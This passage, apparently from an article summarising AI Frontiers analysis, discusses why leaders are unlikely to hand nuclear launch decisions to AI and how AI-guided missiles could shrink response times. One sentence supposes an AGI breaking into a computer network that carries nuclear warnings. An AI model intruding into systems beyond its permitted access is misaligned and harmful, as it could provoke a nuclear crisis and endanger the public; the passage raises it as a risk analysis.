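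The main reason is political. Elected leaders tend to trust their own judgement, and voters would probably punish anyone who proposed handing over the decision. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

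This is a strong argument about the launch order, and it does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. It does not apply to conventional weapons or cyberattacks, where leaders already delegate much more and the pressure for speed is greater. Those operations could still cause a nuclear crisis, for example if an AGI broke into a computer network that also carried nuclear warnings.

Leaders may also keep the decision but have less time to make it. AI Frontiers warns that new missiles, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A president with six minutes to respond to an AI system's report of an attack would still decide whether to launch, but would have little chance to check whether the report was true.
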